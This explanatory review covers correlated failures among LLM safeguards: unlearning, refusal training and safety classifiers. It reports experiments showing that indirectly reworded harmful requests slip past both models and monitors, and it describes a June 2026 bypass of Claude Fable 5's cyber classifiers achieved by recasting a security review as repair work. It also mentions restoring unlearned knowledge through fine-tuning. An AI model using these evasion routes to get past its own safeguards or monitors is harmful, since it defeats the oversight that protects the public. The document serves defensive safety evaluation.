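# Common-mode failures of knowledge removal, refusal training and safety classifiers in language models

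## Three kinds of safeguard and what it means for them to fail together

Large language models learn to produce text from very large collections of writing, some of which could help a person build a weapon or break into a computer system. Developers use three kinds of safeguard to try to stop their models from passing on such help. Knowledge removal covers any method meant to leave the model without the hazardous knowledge. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests that it could answer. Safety classifiers, or guards, are separate models that check what users ask and what the main model answers, and flag or block whatever looks dangerous.

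Large deployments usually use more than one safeguard. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) say developers rarely state their reasoning for this, which is usually that one detector may catch what another misses. That works to the extent that the safeguards miss different things. When one kind of request gets past all of them for the same reason, engineers call this a common-mode failure, and several layers may then protect little better than one.

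### One request, from training to answer

Suppose a user asks a deployed model for help with a step in making a chemical weapon. The earliest safeguard is pretraining data filtering, in which the developer removes documents on a hazardous subject from the training data before the model learns from them. If the filter removed the documents that explain this step, and nothing else in the data taught it, the model cannot give a good answer, however the user words the question.

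Filters let some documents through, and a developer may find out only after training that a model has capabilities it should not have. Unlearning changes a model that has already been trained. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal as a model that no longer shows the knowledge contained in a chosen set of examples but performs as before on everything else. Some methods look for the particular weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that encode the unwanted knowledge, and edit or delete them. Another, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse on the unwanted text to make the model worse at predicting it. With any of these methods, it is hard to tell whether the knowledge is gone or the model has only stopped showing it. Shallow unlearning leaves the knowledge in the weights, where a small change can bring it back,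 while after durable removal someone would have to teach it to the model again almost from scratch.

Refusal training also changes the weights, but it leaves the knowledge in place. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines such requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite earlier work which found that this behaviour is mostly concentrated in the first few tokens, or word fragments, of the model's answer. An input that gets the model past those tokens without a refusal has therefore bypassed much of the safeguard.

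The third kind of safeguard is the safety classifier. One classifier may check the user's request and block it before it reaches the model. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers that pass through the network) instead of text, may raise a flag while the model computes its answer. Another classifier may check the finished answer. The stack that Alotaibi and Ahmed studied also had cruder parts. A likelihood filter blocked prompts made of improbable text, and a perturbation aggregator ran several slightly garbled copies of each prompt and took a vote.

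The user gets a dangerous answer only if the model has the knowledge or can work it out, does not refuse, and produces text that every classifier lets through.

### What an attacker can reach

This describes a user who can only write prompts, in a chat window or through a programming interface. Two other kinds of access remove some of the safeguards.

Some developers sell hosted fine-tuning, in which the developer trains a copy of the model on a customer's examples and keeps that copy on its own machines. The developer can still run classifiers around the copy and can also inspect the training examples. But refusal training and unlearning exist only in the model's weights, which the customer's examples change. Even benign fine-tuning, which is further training on harmless data, can weaken safeguards.

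Someone who has a model's weights, because the developer published them or a thief copied them, can run the model on their own computer without a classifier. They can also tamper with the model, which means changing its weights or activations directly. Barez and colleagues list several studies in which fine-tuning on a few examples restored unlearned knowledge, and others that extracted it by analysing the model's internals.

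| Safeguard | Prompts only | Hosted fine-tuning | Possession of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data filtering | In place | In place, unless the customer's examples teach the missing subject | In place until someone trains the model on the missing subject |
| Unlearning | In place | Exposed to further training | Exposed to further training and direct tampering |
| Refusal training | In place | Exposed, even to harmless examples | Exposed to further training and direct tampering |
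| Classifiers and probes | In place | In place, and the developer can screen the training examples too | Gone, unless the holder chooses to run them |

The number of layers in a system therefore depends on who is attacking it. A developer may have good evidence that its safety classifier stops nine in ten harmful requests, but that evidence doesn't apply to someone who has downloaded the model and can run it without the classifier.

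### Scores for single safeguards, and WMDP

Researchers usually judge refusal training and classifiers by their attack success rate, the share of harmful attempts that end in a harmful answer. For a classifier, they also measure the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests it flags, because a classifier that blocked everything would have an attack success rate of zero.

Knowledge removal needs a different test, and the common one is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. A public exam on how to make weapons would itself spread the information, so the questions cover closely related or prerequisite knowledge instead. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. If a model scored far above 25% before removal and scores about 25% afterwards, while its results on general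 tests have barely changed, the developer has fair evidence that the model can no longer pick out the right answers when asked directly.

Shallow unlearning and durable removal both produce chance-level scores on WMDP, so to tell them apart an evaluator has to attack the model, for instance by fine-tuning it a little and repeating the test. A high score does not prove that a model could guide a novice through months of laboratory work, which is much harder than recognising the correct option among four. A low score does not rule out help either. Barez and colleagues argue that a model may rebuild a removed capability by recombining harmless knowledge that it kept. They also warn that too much attention to a few measures leads evaluators to neglect other ways of drawing out the knowledge. WMDP also does not measure refusals or classifiers, which may be excellent or absent in a model with any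 score.

### Shared cause, coincidence and chain reaction

Good scores for each safeguard do not measure how often they fail on the same request. In a 2014 entry, Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, defines *common mode failure* as the failure of two or more structures, systems or components "in the same manner or mode due to a single event or cause". Usage varies, and guidance from SaRS, the British Safety and Reliability Society, keeps "common-mode" for items that fail in the same way and calls the wider class common-cause failure. The wider sense is the useful one for language models because a single cause can make safeguards fail in different ways. For example, if a harmful request is phrased in a way that neither the classifier's nor the model's training examples covered, the classifier may fail to flag it and the model may answer it.

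Two safeguards can also fail together by coincidence. If each misses one harmful request in ten, and the misses are independent, about one harmful request in a hundred will get past both. An evaluator can't tell from one joint failure whether it was a coincidence. To detect a shared cause, the evaluator has to run many requests through both safeguards and check whether they fail together more often than they would by chance.

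In a chain reaction, the failure of one layer causes the next to fail. For example, a developer might save money by running an expensive classifier only on conversations that a cheap one has already flagged. When the cheap one misses a request, the expensive one never runs, even though it might have caught the request easily. The IADC Lexicon, under *Common Cause Failure*, quotes an international standard for the oil and gas industry that excludes such cases by specifying that failures from a common cause "are not consequences of each other". The two kinds of failure need different repairs. The developer can fix the chain reaction by sending every conversation to both classifiers, but that would not help if both missed the same phrasing.

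### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Concern about shared failures in software goes back to N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, the versions run on the same inputs, and a vote decides the output. The method was already in use in the 1980s, in the wing-flap controls of the Airbus A310 and in Swedish railway signalling. It was expected to improve reliability on the assumption that programs written independently would also fail independently, but few had tested this.

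Knight and Leveson published a large test of the independence assumption in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment. The 27 programs then ran on one million further cases each, and Knight and Leveson compared the results with those of a reference version that had already been through several million tests.

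Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. Eight programs failed at once on two of those cases.

The mistakes behind this were ordinary. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is not true at limited numerical precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson could not attribute the common faults to shared training, since in their early analysis all of them appeared in programs from both universities, and they did not think the specification was at fault. Some parts of the problem were probably harder than others,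 and different programmers made mistakes on those same parts.

They cautioned that the experiment covered only one application, that the programs were small, and that most of the programmers had little professional experience. They also did not conclude that using several versions is useless, and later analysis supports them. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that voting systems of three programs from the experiment were on average ten times as reliable as single programs. However, some of those trios did considerably worse than some of the single programs, so the average does not guarantee that any particular system will be more reliable.

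### The arithmetic of two layers

For two safeguards that face the same request, the chance that both fail is

joint failure = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the first and second layers miss a harmful request, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses. The correlation is zero when a miss by one layer gives no information about the other, positive when they tend to miss the same requests, and negative when each tends to catch what the other misses. The product p₁p₂ is the joint failure rate of independent layers. The rest of the formula corrects for dependence, and the square root in it measures how much the two layers' results vary from request to request.

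If two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests and their failures are independent, ρ is zero and both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If ρ is 0.5, the square root is 0.09 and the joint failure rate is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. More than five times as many harmful requests get through, even though each layer still misses 10% on its own.

Real systems can come close to this. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested gates that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions, and 5.2% of the dangerous actions got past both. When one of these judges was paired with a list of fixed text patterns instead, their misses were close to independent. The test did not include an attacker who adapted to the gates.

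Even at ρ = 0.5, the second layer helps by cutting misses from 10% to 5.5%. Alotaibi and Ahmed make the general point that a second layer lowers the risk whenever it blocks anything the first admits. But correlation prevents the much larger reduction, to 1%, that a developer would have claimed by multiplying the two miss rates. Adding layers can also leave more harmless requests unanswered, since a flag from any one layer may be enough to block a request.

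ρ is easy to misread when the layers differ in strength. Suppose the first layer misses 10% of requests and the second misses 40%, including every request that the first misses. The second layer then adds no protection, because the pair lets through the same 10% as the first layer alone. But ρ is only about 0.41, lower than in the example where the second layer nearly halved the risk. This is because, as Alotaibi and Ahmed note, the correlation between two yes-or-no results can reach 1 only if both have the same overall rate.

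Their other caution is that the formula applies to "the same request", so it assumes both layers see identical input. In a deployed system, the layers run in sequence, and a layer that rewords a prompt or adds an instruction before it changes the next layer's input. Tests that attack each safeguard with prompts tailored to it give p₁ and p₂ but leave ρ unknown.

### Why separate designs still share failures

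Having different people build the layers by different methods does not guarantee that ρ will be near zero. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, explains why with the example of an emergency cooling system that has two similar pumps and needs only one. If the first pump does not start, this suggests that the environment is hard on all pumps of this type, so the second is more likely to fail than it seemed before.

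For software, difficult inputs take the place of stressful environments. In a 1985 model by Eckhardt and Lee, described by Littlewood and colleagues, an input's difficulty is the probability that it would cause a failure in a program picked at random from all those that developers might write. The probability that two independently written programs both fail is then the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. The variance is zero if all inputs are equally hard and positive otherwise.

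Suppose two language-model safeguards each miss 73% of the hardest tenth of harmful requests and 3% of the rest, so each misses 10% overall. Even if their misses are completely independent on any given request, they will both miss the same 5.4% of harmful requests, almost exactly the figure for ρ = 0.5, only because some requests are harder than others. This could happen even if the safeguards' builders never spoke to each other.

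Attackers make joint failures more likely because they choose the inputs. Littlewood and colleagues stress that a reliability figure belongs to a program in a particular environment, and that tests on one mix of inputs do not predict performance on another. If attackers learn to send only requests from the hardest tenth, each of the two safeguards in this example misses 73% of them, and 53% get past both. A developer who had measured the safeguards on ordinary harmful requests would have expected 5.4% to get past both, even after measuring the correlation correctly.

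Littlewood and a colleague, Miller, extended the model to cases where the developers force the versions to differ, for example by requiring different methods. What is hard for one method may then be easy for the other, and the correlation can fall, in theory even below zero. Littlewood and colleagues add that two methods that are each somewhat worse than the best available can make a better pair if their weaknesses differ enough. They currently see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real system, and they advise measuring the dependence.

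Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, extend this to systems under deliberate attack. They argue, against some security specialists, that probabilities still apply when an attacker acts on purpose, because the defender does not know what the attacker will try or when an attack will succeed. For defence in depth, they recommend "tailored diversity", in which each successive layer should be especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others. By that standard, a second guard trained on much the same examples as the first is a poor choice even if it scores well, and a developer might do better with a weaker safeguard that catches the requests the first one misses.

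## Softly worded requests that both the model and its monitors miss

Someone who wants dangerous help can state the aim outright or only imply it. Refusal training and safety classifiers should give the same result either way, because the answer would do the same harm. The preprint *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tests whether they do. It reports a model's refusals and the results from seven monitors (guards and probes that flag harmful requests) on the same reworded requests, so it shows how often the model and its monitors fail together.

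### The same request in three wordings

Karne began with 714 harmful requests from three public test sets. A language model graded how openly each one stated its aim. It then wrote the missing versions, so that every request had an indirect form that implies the aim, a direct form that states it plainly, and a blunt form that softens nothing. Two language-model judges checked that the rewriting had not changed what was requested. Karne dropped 67 requests, mostly because the rewriting had failed or the model had refused to do it, leaving 647.

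One of the judges was the model that had written the new versions, so the human check matters. Two annotators reviewed 100 sets of three versions and judged the versions to be requests for the same thing in 97% and 100% of the sets. They picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83% of the sets, but often rated the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one. The contrast between indirect wording and the other two is therefore more reliable than the contrast between direct and blunt.

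Karne sent each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight model from Google, and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 12 of the 647 requests when they were blunt, 71 when direct and 340 when indirect. Karne calls 344 of the requests flipped because the model always refused the blunt form but answered a softer one. Qwen3-32B, a second open model, answered 27 blunt requests and 482 indirect ones.

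To check whether the softened requests were milder and the model was right to answer them, Karne had the answers graded against the original request instead of the softened one. For 297 of the 344 flipped requests, two automated graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful. Human annotators graded a sample of 200 answers and rated nearly all of them harmful.

### Requests that the monitors flag and requests that the model answers

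A monitor scores each request and flags those that score above a threshold the developer chooses. Karne set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary user prompts, and kept that threshold for all three wordings. Four of the seven monitors were guards that read only the request's text, and two were probes on Gemma's activations. The seventh was Latent Guard, which compares a request's activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless requests.

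All seven monitors flagged more requests as the wording became blunter. Llama Guard 3, for example, flagged 15% of the indirect requests and 94% of the blunt ones. Each of the four text guards let through between 153 and 321 of the 344 flipped requests in a wording that the model answered. The probes and Latent Guard each let through between 259 and 270.

A common summary measure obscures much of this. It is the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. Qwen3Guard reached 0.85 on indirect requests, yet it passed 245 of the 344 flipped requests. The measure also counts all harmful requests equally, although flagging one that the model would refuse anyway prevents no harm. Karne therefore calculated each monitor's recall, the share of harmful requests it flags, separately for requests the model answered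 and requests it refused. For indirect requests, every monitor had higher recall on those the model refused.

Those two groups contain different requests, so the gap might only mean that the model answers milder requests and the monitors flag more serious ones. Karne split the requests into eight kinds of harm, and within each kind the four guards together still caught more of what the model refused than of what it answered. Requests within one kind of harm could still differ in severity. The rewording results are better evidence because they compare each request with a reworded version of itself.

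### The correlation between refusals and monitors

These figures are enough to apply the two-layer formula from the previous section. On indirect requests, the model fails to refuse 52.6% and Qwen3Guard misses 60%. If the failures were independent, 31.6% of the requests (0.526 × 0.60) would get past both. But the guard misses 74% of the requests that the model answers, so about 38.9% (0.526 × 0.74) get past both. Dividing the excess of 7.3 percentage points by the formula's square-root term, about 0.245 here, gives a ρ of about 0.3.

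The same calculation for the other monitors gives the last column of this table.

| Monitor | Flags, of indirect requests the model refuses | Flags, of indirect requests the model answers | Flipped requests passed, of 344 | ρ with the model's failures on indirect requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 | 0.3 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 | 0.2 |
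| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 | 0.1 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 | 0.5 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 | 0.4 |

The three monitors that read the model's activations flag more of the requests the model refuses than any text guard does, but fewer of the requests it answers than any text guard except Llama Guard 3. Their failures therefore match the model's most closely, which makes them a poor second check on the requests it answers.

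For Qwen3Guard, the correlation raises the share of requests that get through by a little under a quarter. The larger problem is that both layers do badly on indirect requests. A ρ of 0.3 also leaves out part of the shared cause, because the calculation covers only indirectly worded requests. In an even mix of the three wordings, the model would answer 21.8% of requests and Qwen3Guard would miss 24%. If their failures were independent, 5.2% of requests would get past both, but the share calculated from Karne's figures is about 14.3%, and ρ rises to about 0.5. Indirect wording makes a request harder for both layers, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of difficult inputs.

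### Explicitness as a shared cue

Karne attributes these failures to the model and the guards both treating explicitness as a sign of harm. Some of the evidence comes from the models' activations. The difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests gives a direction, and a request's position along it is a rough internal measure of harm. In Gemma, the flipped requests scored 3.8 standard deviations lower on this measure in the wording that the model answered than in the blunt wording. In Qwen3Guard, the same requests scored 2.1 standard deviations lower.

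Those readings show only that wording and verdict are correlated. To test whether wording affects the verdict, Karne measured the average difference in Qwen3Guard's activations between blunt and indirect versions of half the requests. Karne then added that difference to the activations for indirect requests from the other half, leaving their text unchanged, so that the guard processed them as if they were blunter. Without the addition, the guard flagged 26% of the indirect requests that Gemma had answered. It flagged 91% with half the average difference added and 100% with all of it. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

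The difference between the guard's activations on blunt and indirect requests might reflect harm as well as wording, so Karne ran two further versions of the test. In the first, Karne removed the component along the guard's harm direction from the added difference, and the full step still raised the flag rate to 85%. In the second, the difference came from blunt and indirect versions of harmless requests, and the full step raised the rate to 96%. This is good evidence that bluntness itself affects Qwen3Guard's verdict, but it covers only one guard, and removing one direction does not remove every trace of harm from the activations, as Karne acknowledges.

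A larger study, *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026), supports part of this account. It tested 38 monitors that read activations on 15 open models. Monitors that read the end of the user's request, as Karne's linear probe and Latent Guard do, responded mostly to wording and only weakly to whether the model would refuse. Just before the reply begins, the best monitors largely copied the model's own decision, so they tend to miss the harmful requests that it fails to refuse. This is a more direct cause of shared failure than explicitness.

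Mishra and colleagues also found that, in each of three models they examined closely, between 366 and 568 of 750 requests wrapped in a persuasive argument received an answer and passed both Latent Guard and Llama Guard 3. However, they counted any reply without a familiar refusal phrase as an answer. When they checked 135 replies that this rule had counted as answers to harmful requests, only 13 gave harmful help, so the number of requests that got harmful help past both monitors is probably much smaller.

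Latent Guard had looked much better in the paper that introduced it, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025). There it recognised 42% to 75% of the persuasive requests that had got past three smaller models, while Llama Guard 3 recognised 0% to 18%. But Zhao and colleagues used default thresholds rather than setting the two monitors to the same false positive rate. When Mishra and colleagues matched those rates and tested both monitors on their own reworded requests, Llama Guard 3 caught more than Latent Guard in every model. Zhao and colleagues also observed that persuasive rewording can lower a model's internal reading of harm, while some other attacks suppress the refusal and leave the reading high.

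Karne and Balaji (2026) found in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* that people could usually recognise implied harm that the guards missed. The researchers added a harmful reason to ordinary kitchen tasks for a robot, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. Three guards flagged 92% to 98% of the instructions when the reason was blunt and 0% to 6% when it was only implied. Human annotators recognised the harm in 82% of the implied cases, though they also marked 10% of the harmless instructions as harmful. The robot models cannot refuse, so the study tests only the guards. It also shares an author with the original experiment.

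### Why more monitors barely help

Karne tested whether two monitors together would catch what each one misses, trying all 21 pairs of the seven monitors and flagging a request if either monitor in the pair did. The best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, let through 108 of the flipped requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. But the pair also flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts instead of 1%. At a 1.8% false positive rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone let through 116.

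When Karne held each pair of monitors to a combined false positive rate of 1%, the best pair let through 163 requests, more than the best single monitor. Averaging the two monitors' rankings instead reduced that pair's total to 133, but none of the other 20 pairs beat the best single monitor this way. When all seven monitors were combined at the same 1% rate, with a request flagged if any one of them flagged it, they let through 184.

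Stacking does badly mainly because each monitor misses so many of these requests, and because two monitors need stricter thresholds to keep their combined false positives at 1%. Karne instead attributes the result to the monitors missing the same prompts, but their misses within this set are not far from independent. In 15 of the 21 pairs, both monitors missed a flipped request more often than independence would predict, but the excess was never more than 23 of the 344 requests. A strong shared cause is still possible, since indirect wording is hard for every layer.

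Raising the permitted false positive rate helps more. At 10%, WildGuard passes only 39 flipped requests, compared with 177 at 1%, but few developers would accept flagging one harmless prompt in ten. The 1% figures also depend on which harmless prompts are used to set the threshold. When Karne used a different collection of chat logs, WildGuard passed 258 flipped requests.

### Retraining a guard on different wordings

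If wording is the problem, training might teach a guard to ignore it. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard with 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197. The recall figures below are for test requests that the model answers when they are worded indirectly. All versions again flag 1% of ordinary prompts.

| Training data | Recall | False positives on indirect harmless requests | False positives on harmless requests with alarming words |
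|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing harmless scores | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

The 98% comes from a guard whose training data used all three wordings only in harmful requests. It had learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm, so it flagged about one in six harmless requests that were worded indirectly. Using the same three wordings in the harmless training examples cut this false-positive rate to 1.1% but lowered recall by nine points.

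The guard still had trouble with words such as "kill" in harmless requests, such as a question about stopping a computer process. Karne tried to fix this by adding 1,350 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, taken from an existing test set, to the training data. Most of them were worded indirectly, so the guard learned to treat indirect wording as safe. Training on them together with the harmful requests in their original wording cut recall to 4%. The last recipe in the table worked better because it put alarming words into harmless requests at all three levels of explicitness.

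The test requests came from the same rewriting process as the training requests, which probably inflates the results. On 24 outside sets of harmful requests, training the guard on both kinds of request in three wordings raised its average recall from 44% to 55%. Its recall on the persuasive requests in those sets rose from 8% to 36%, but reached only 23% with the last recipe. Llama Guard 3 showed a similar pattern after retraining, but it flagged 30% of harmless requests that contained alarming words. The additions in the last recipe reduced this to 13%. Retraining can therefore make a guard much less dependent on wording, but a developer has to test the new guard on several kinds of harmless traffic before relying on the gain.

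### What durable removal should change

Karne tested open models on single messages in English, and the joint figures come from this one preprint. Reframing also played a part in the June 2026 bypass of a commercial model, Claude Fable 5, but these figures don't establish ρ for any commercial system. The monitors also checked only requests. A classifier that checks the finished answer might catch harmful content however politely the user asked for it, but surface cues can mislead these classifiers too. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that a refusal phrase at the start of a harmful answer can make a guard pass it.

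The experiment did not include knowledge removal, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. Refusal training and guards both depend on recognising a request as harmful, and wording can mislead that judgement. Durable removal does not depend on this recognition, so its failures should correlate little with how explicit a request is. If removal left a model able to help with one in ten hazardous requests, regardless of their wording and of which ones the other layers miss, the 38.9% that get past Gemma and Qwen3Guard would fall to 3.9%.

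That would apply to only some of the requests. Fraud, misinformation, and hate and harassment account for 330 of the 647, and a model needs little rare technical knowledge to help with most of them. Removal has an obvious use in biology, but the set may contain too few biology requests to test this, because most of the 29 requests that the rewriting model refused were biological.

Shallow unlearning might not give the same protection. A model trained to withhold knowledge when questions state their subject openly might still reveal it when asked indirectly, and the unlearning would then fail on the same requests as the refusals and the guards. An evaluator could test this by putting the same hazardous questions, in all three wordings, to an ordinary model, an unlearned model and a model trained on filtered data. If removal is durable, the share of harmful answers should stay low for all three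 wordings.

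## The bypass of Claude Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon bypassed the restrictions on Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, by presenting a security task as ordinary defensive work. Three days after the model's launch, the US government put export controls on it and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. It is harder to tell what failed in this case than in Karne's work. Karne used open models and could run each safeguard separately, while people who test a commercial product usually see only whether they get an answer.

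### One model with two levels of access

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's main account of these events, both use the same underlying model, and Mythos can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic limited Mythos to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work and put Fable on general sale with stronger safeguards. At launch, AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, described Mythos as the same model without Fable's safety classifiers.

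Fable therefore had the same knowledge of hacking as Mythos, and other safeguards had to keep users from reaching it. Anthropic had trained the model to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers checked requests and answers during each conversation, and the company analysed past use for patterns of misuse, keeping customer data for 30 days to help. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the system handed risky requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

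Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company lists the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute among those it worked with. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that opens up a wide range of harmful behaviour. In the models' system card, Anthropic called breaking the cyber safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

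### The bypass and the suspension

The most detailed public description of what the Amazon researchers did comes from Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read their report at Anthropic's request. She writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a post for Luta Security, the company she founded, that they used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code they had planted flaws in. Fable refused an open request for a security review but complied when the researchers recast the task as repair work. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

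Anthropic added on 30 June that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. On 12 June, the company had mentioned only the discovery of a few minor, previously known flaws. The exploit code and the test scripts may overlap, because one way to test a repair is to try the attack it should stop.

On 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about its findings, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. At 5:21 pm Eastern time the next day, Anthropic received a directive that barred foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable and Mythos. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government approved Mythos's return to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable became available again on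 1 July.

### A bypass into the safety margin

The classifiers let the exchange through and the model did the work, so neither layer stopped the researchers. But the safeguards could still have worked as intended, if Anthropic meant Fable to do such work.

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and it made the margin larger for Fable than for any earlier model. A weak trick may get a user an answer that the classifier would normally block, but probably one that Anthropic blocks only out of caution. Getting clearly harmful help should take a much stronger trick.

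After Fable's return, Anthropic published a list of what the cyber classifiers should and should not block. In the list, "dual use" means useful for both attack and defence.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
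| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, fixing simple or already identified flaws | Allow, apart from accidental blocks |

Most of what the researchers obtained seems to fall under benign or low-risk use, which is why Anthropic calls the bypass minor. The exploit code fits that description less well, since Anthropic lists exploit development among the things the classifiers should block. But that list describes Anthropic's intentions after the redeployment, and the classifiers may have been meant to block different things at launch.

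The classifiers let through something that Anthropic later chose to block. An ambiguous boundary convincingly explains most of it, but that explanation relies heavily on Anthropic's own description of where the boundary lay.

It is much less certain whether refusal training failed, because Anthropic did not say in either of its June statements whether it had trained the model to refuse this kind of work. Even the first refusal could have come from a classifier, since Anthropic notes that users experience the safety margin as the model refusing. Moussouris writes that the researchers gave the same open request to Mythos and Opus, but she mentions a refusal only from Fable. Since Fable and Mythos share a model, this hints that a classifier was responsible.

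If so, the reframing had to get past only one layer, because the model would have done the work anyway. If instead both the model and the classifiers rejected the open request but accepted the reframed one, this was a common-mode failure. Treating explicitness as a sign of harm could have caused it, as in Karne's experiment. The public accounts do not show which happened. Anthropic's statements also do not say whether its misuse monitoring detected the researchers' activity.

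### The dispute over what the bypass exposed

David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, gave the administration's side in a post on X, reported by Tom's Hardware. He described a bypass of the guardrails that separate Fable from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

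Fortune (2026), which spoke to more than half a dozen people involved, also reported a demand to fix or withdraw the model, but accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic received. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 pm giving it 90 minutes to do so, with no details of the threat. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" for dismissing the bypass as isolated.

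Amazon has said little in public. A spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask Amazon for advice on security risks and that the company does not share the details. Unnamed sources told Axios that Amazon's report showed access to parts of Mythos that threaten national security, a much stronger claim than Moussouris's reading of the report supports. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Nolan (2026) relays a report from the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access with it.

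In its defence, Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos. Its tests showed that many weaker models could also find the flaws in the report, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

Many outside security experts sided with Anthropic. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* describes an open letter in which dozens of them called for an end to the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that other commercial and open models could reproduce the results. Moussouris went further and said there had been no real bypass, because defenders need a model to find flaws, fix them and test the repairs. Willison (2026) quotes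 an article in *The Atlantic* that reported Anthropic was not paying her. But the company chose her to review the report, and she acknowledged that the colleagues who signed the letter with her had not yet read the report.

The government's technical case was harder to examine. On 18 June, four Members of Congress (2026) wrote to the Commerce Department to ask for the evaluations behind its decision. They also asked whether the capability was unique to one model and whether the department had held other models to the same standard.

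On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better argument about what the researchers obtained, but it is less convincing about what they could have obtained. The researchers worked with publicly known and planted flaws that weaker models could also find, so their results do not show whether the same reframing would have worked on a flaw that only Mythos could find. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they fell short of Mythos. On that view, a gap in Fable's safeguards matters because of the capabilities they restrict. A test on harder code would address this worry more directly than a comparison with weaker models.

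### Anthropic's criteria for severity

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of any agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began to draft a scale that scores a bypass on four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth** is the number of different offensive tasks or targets it works on.
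- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

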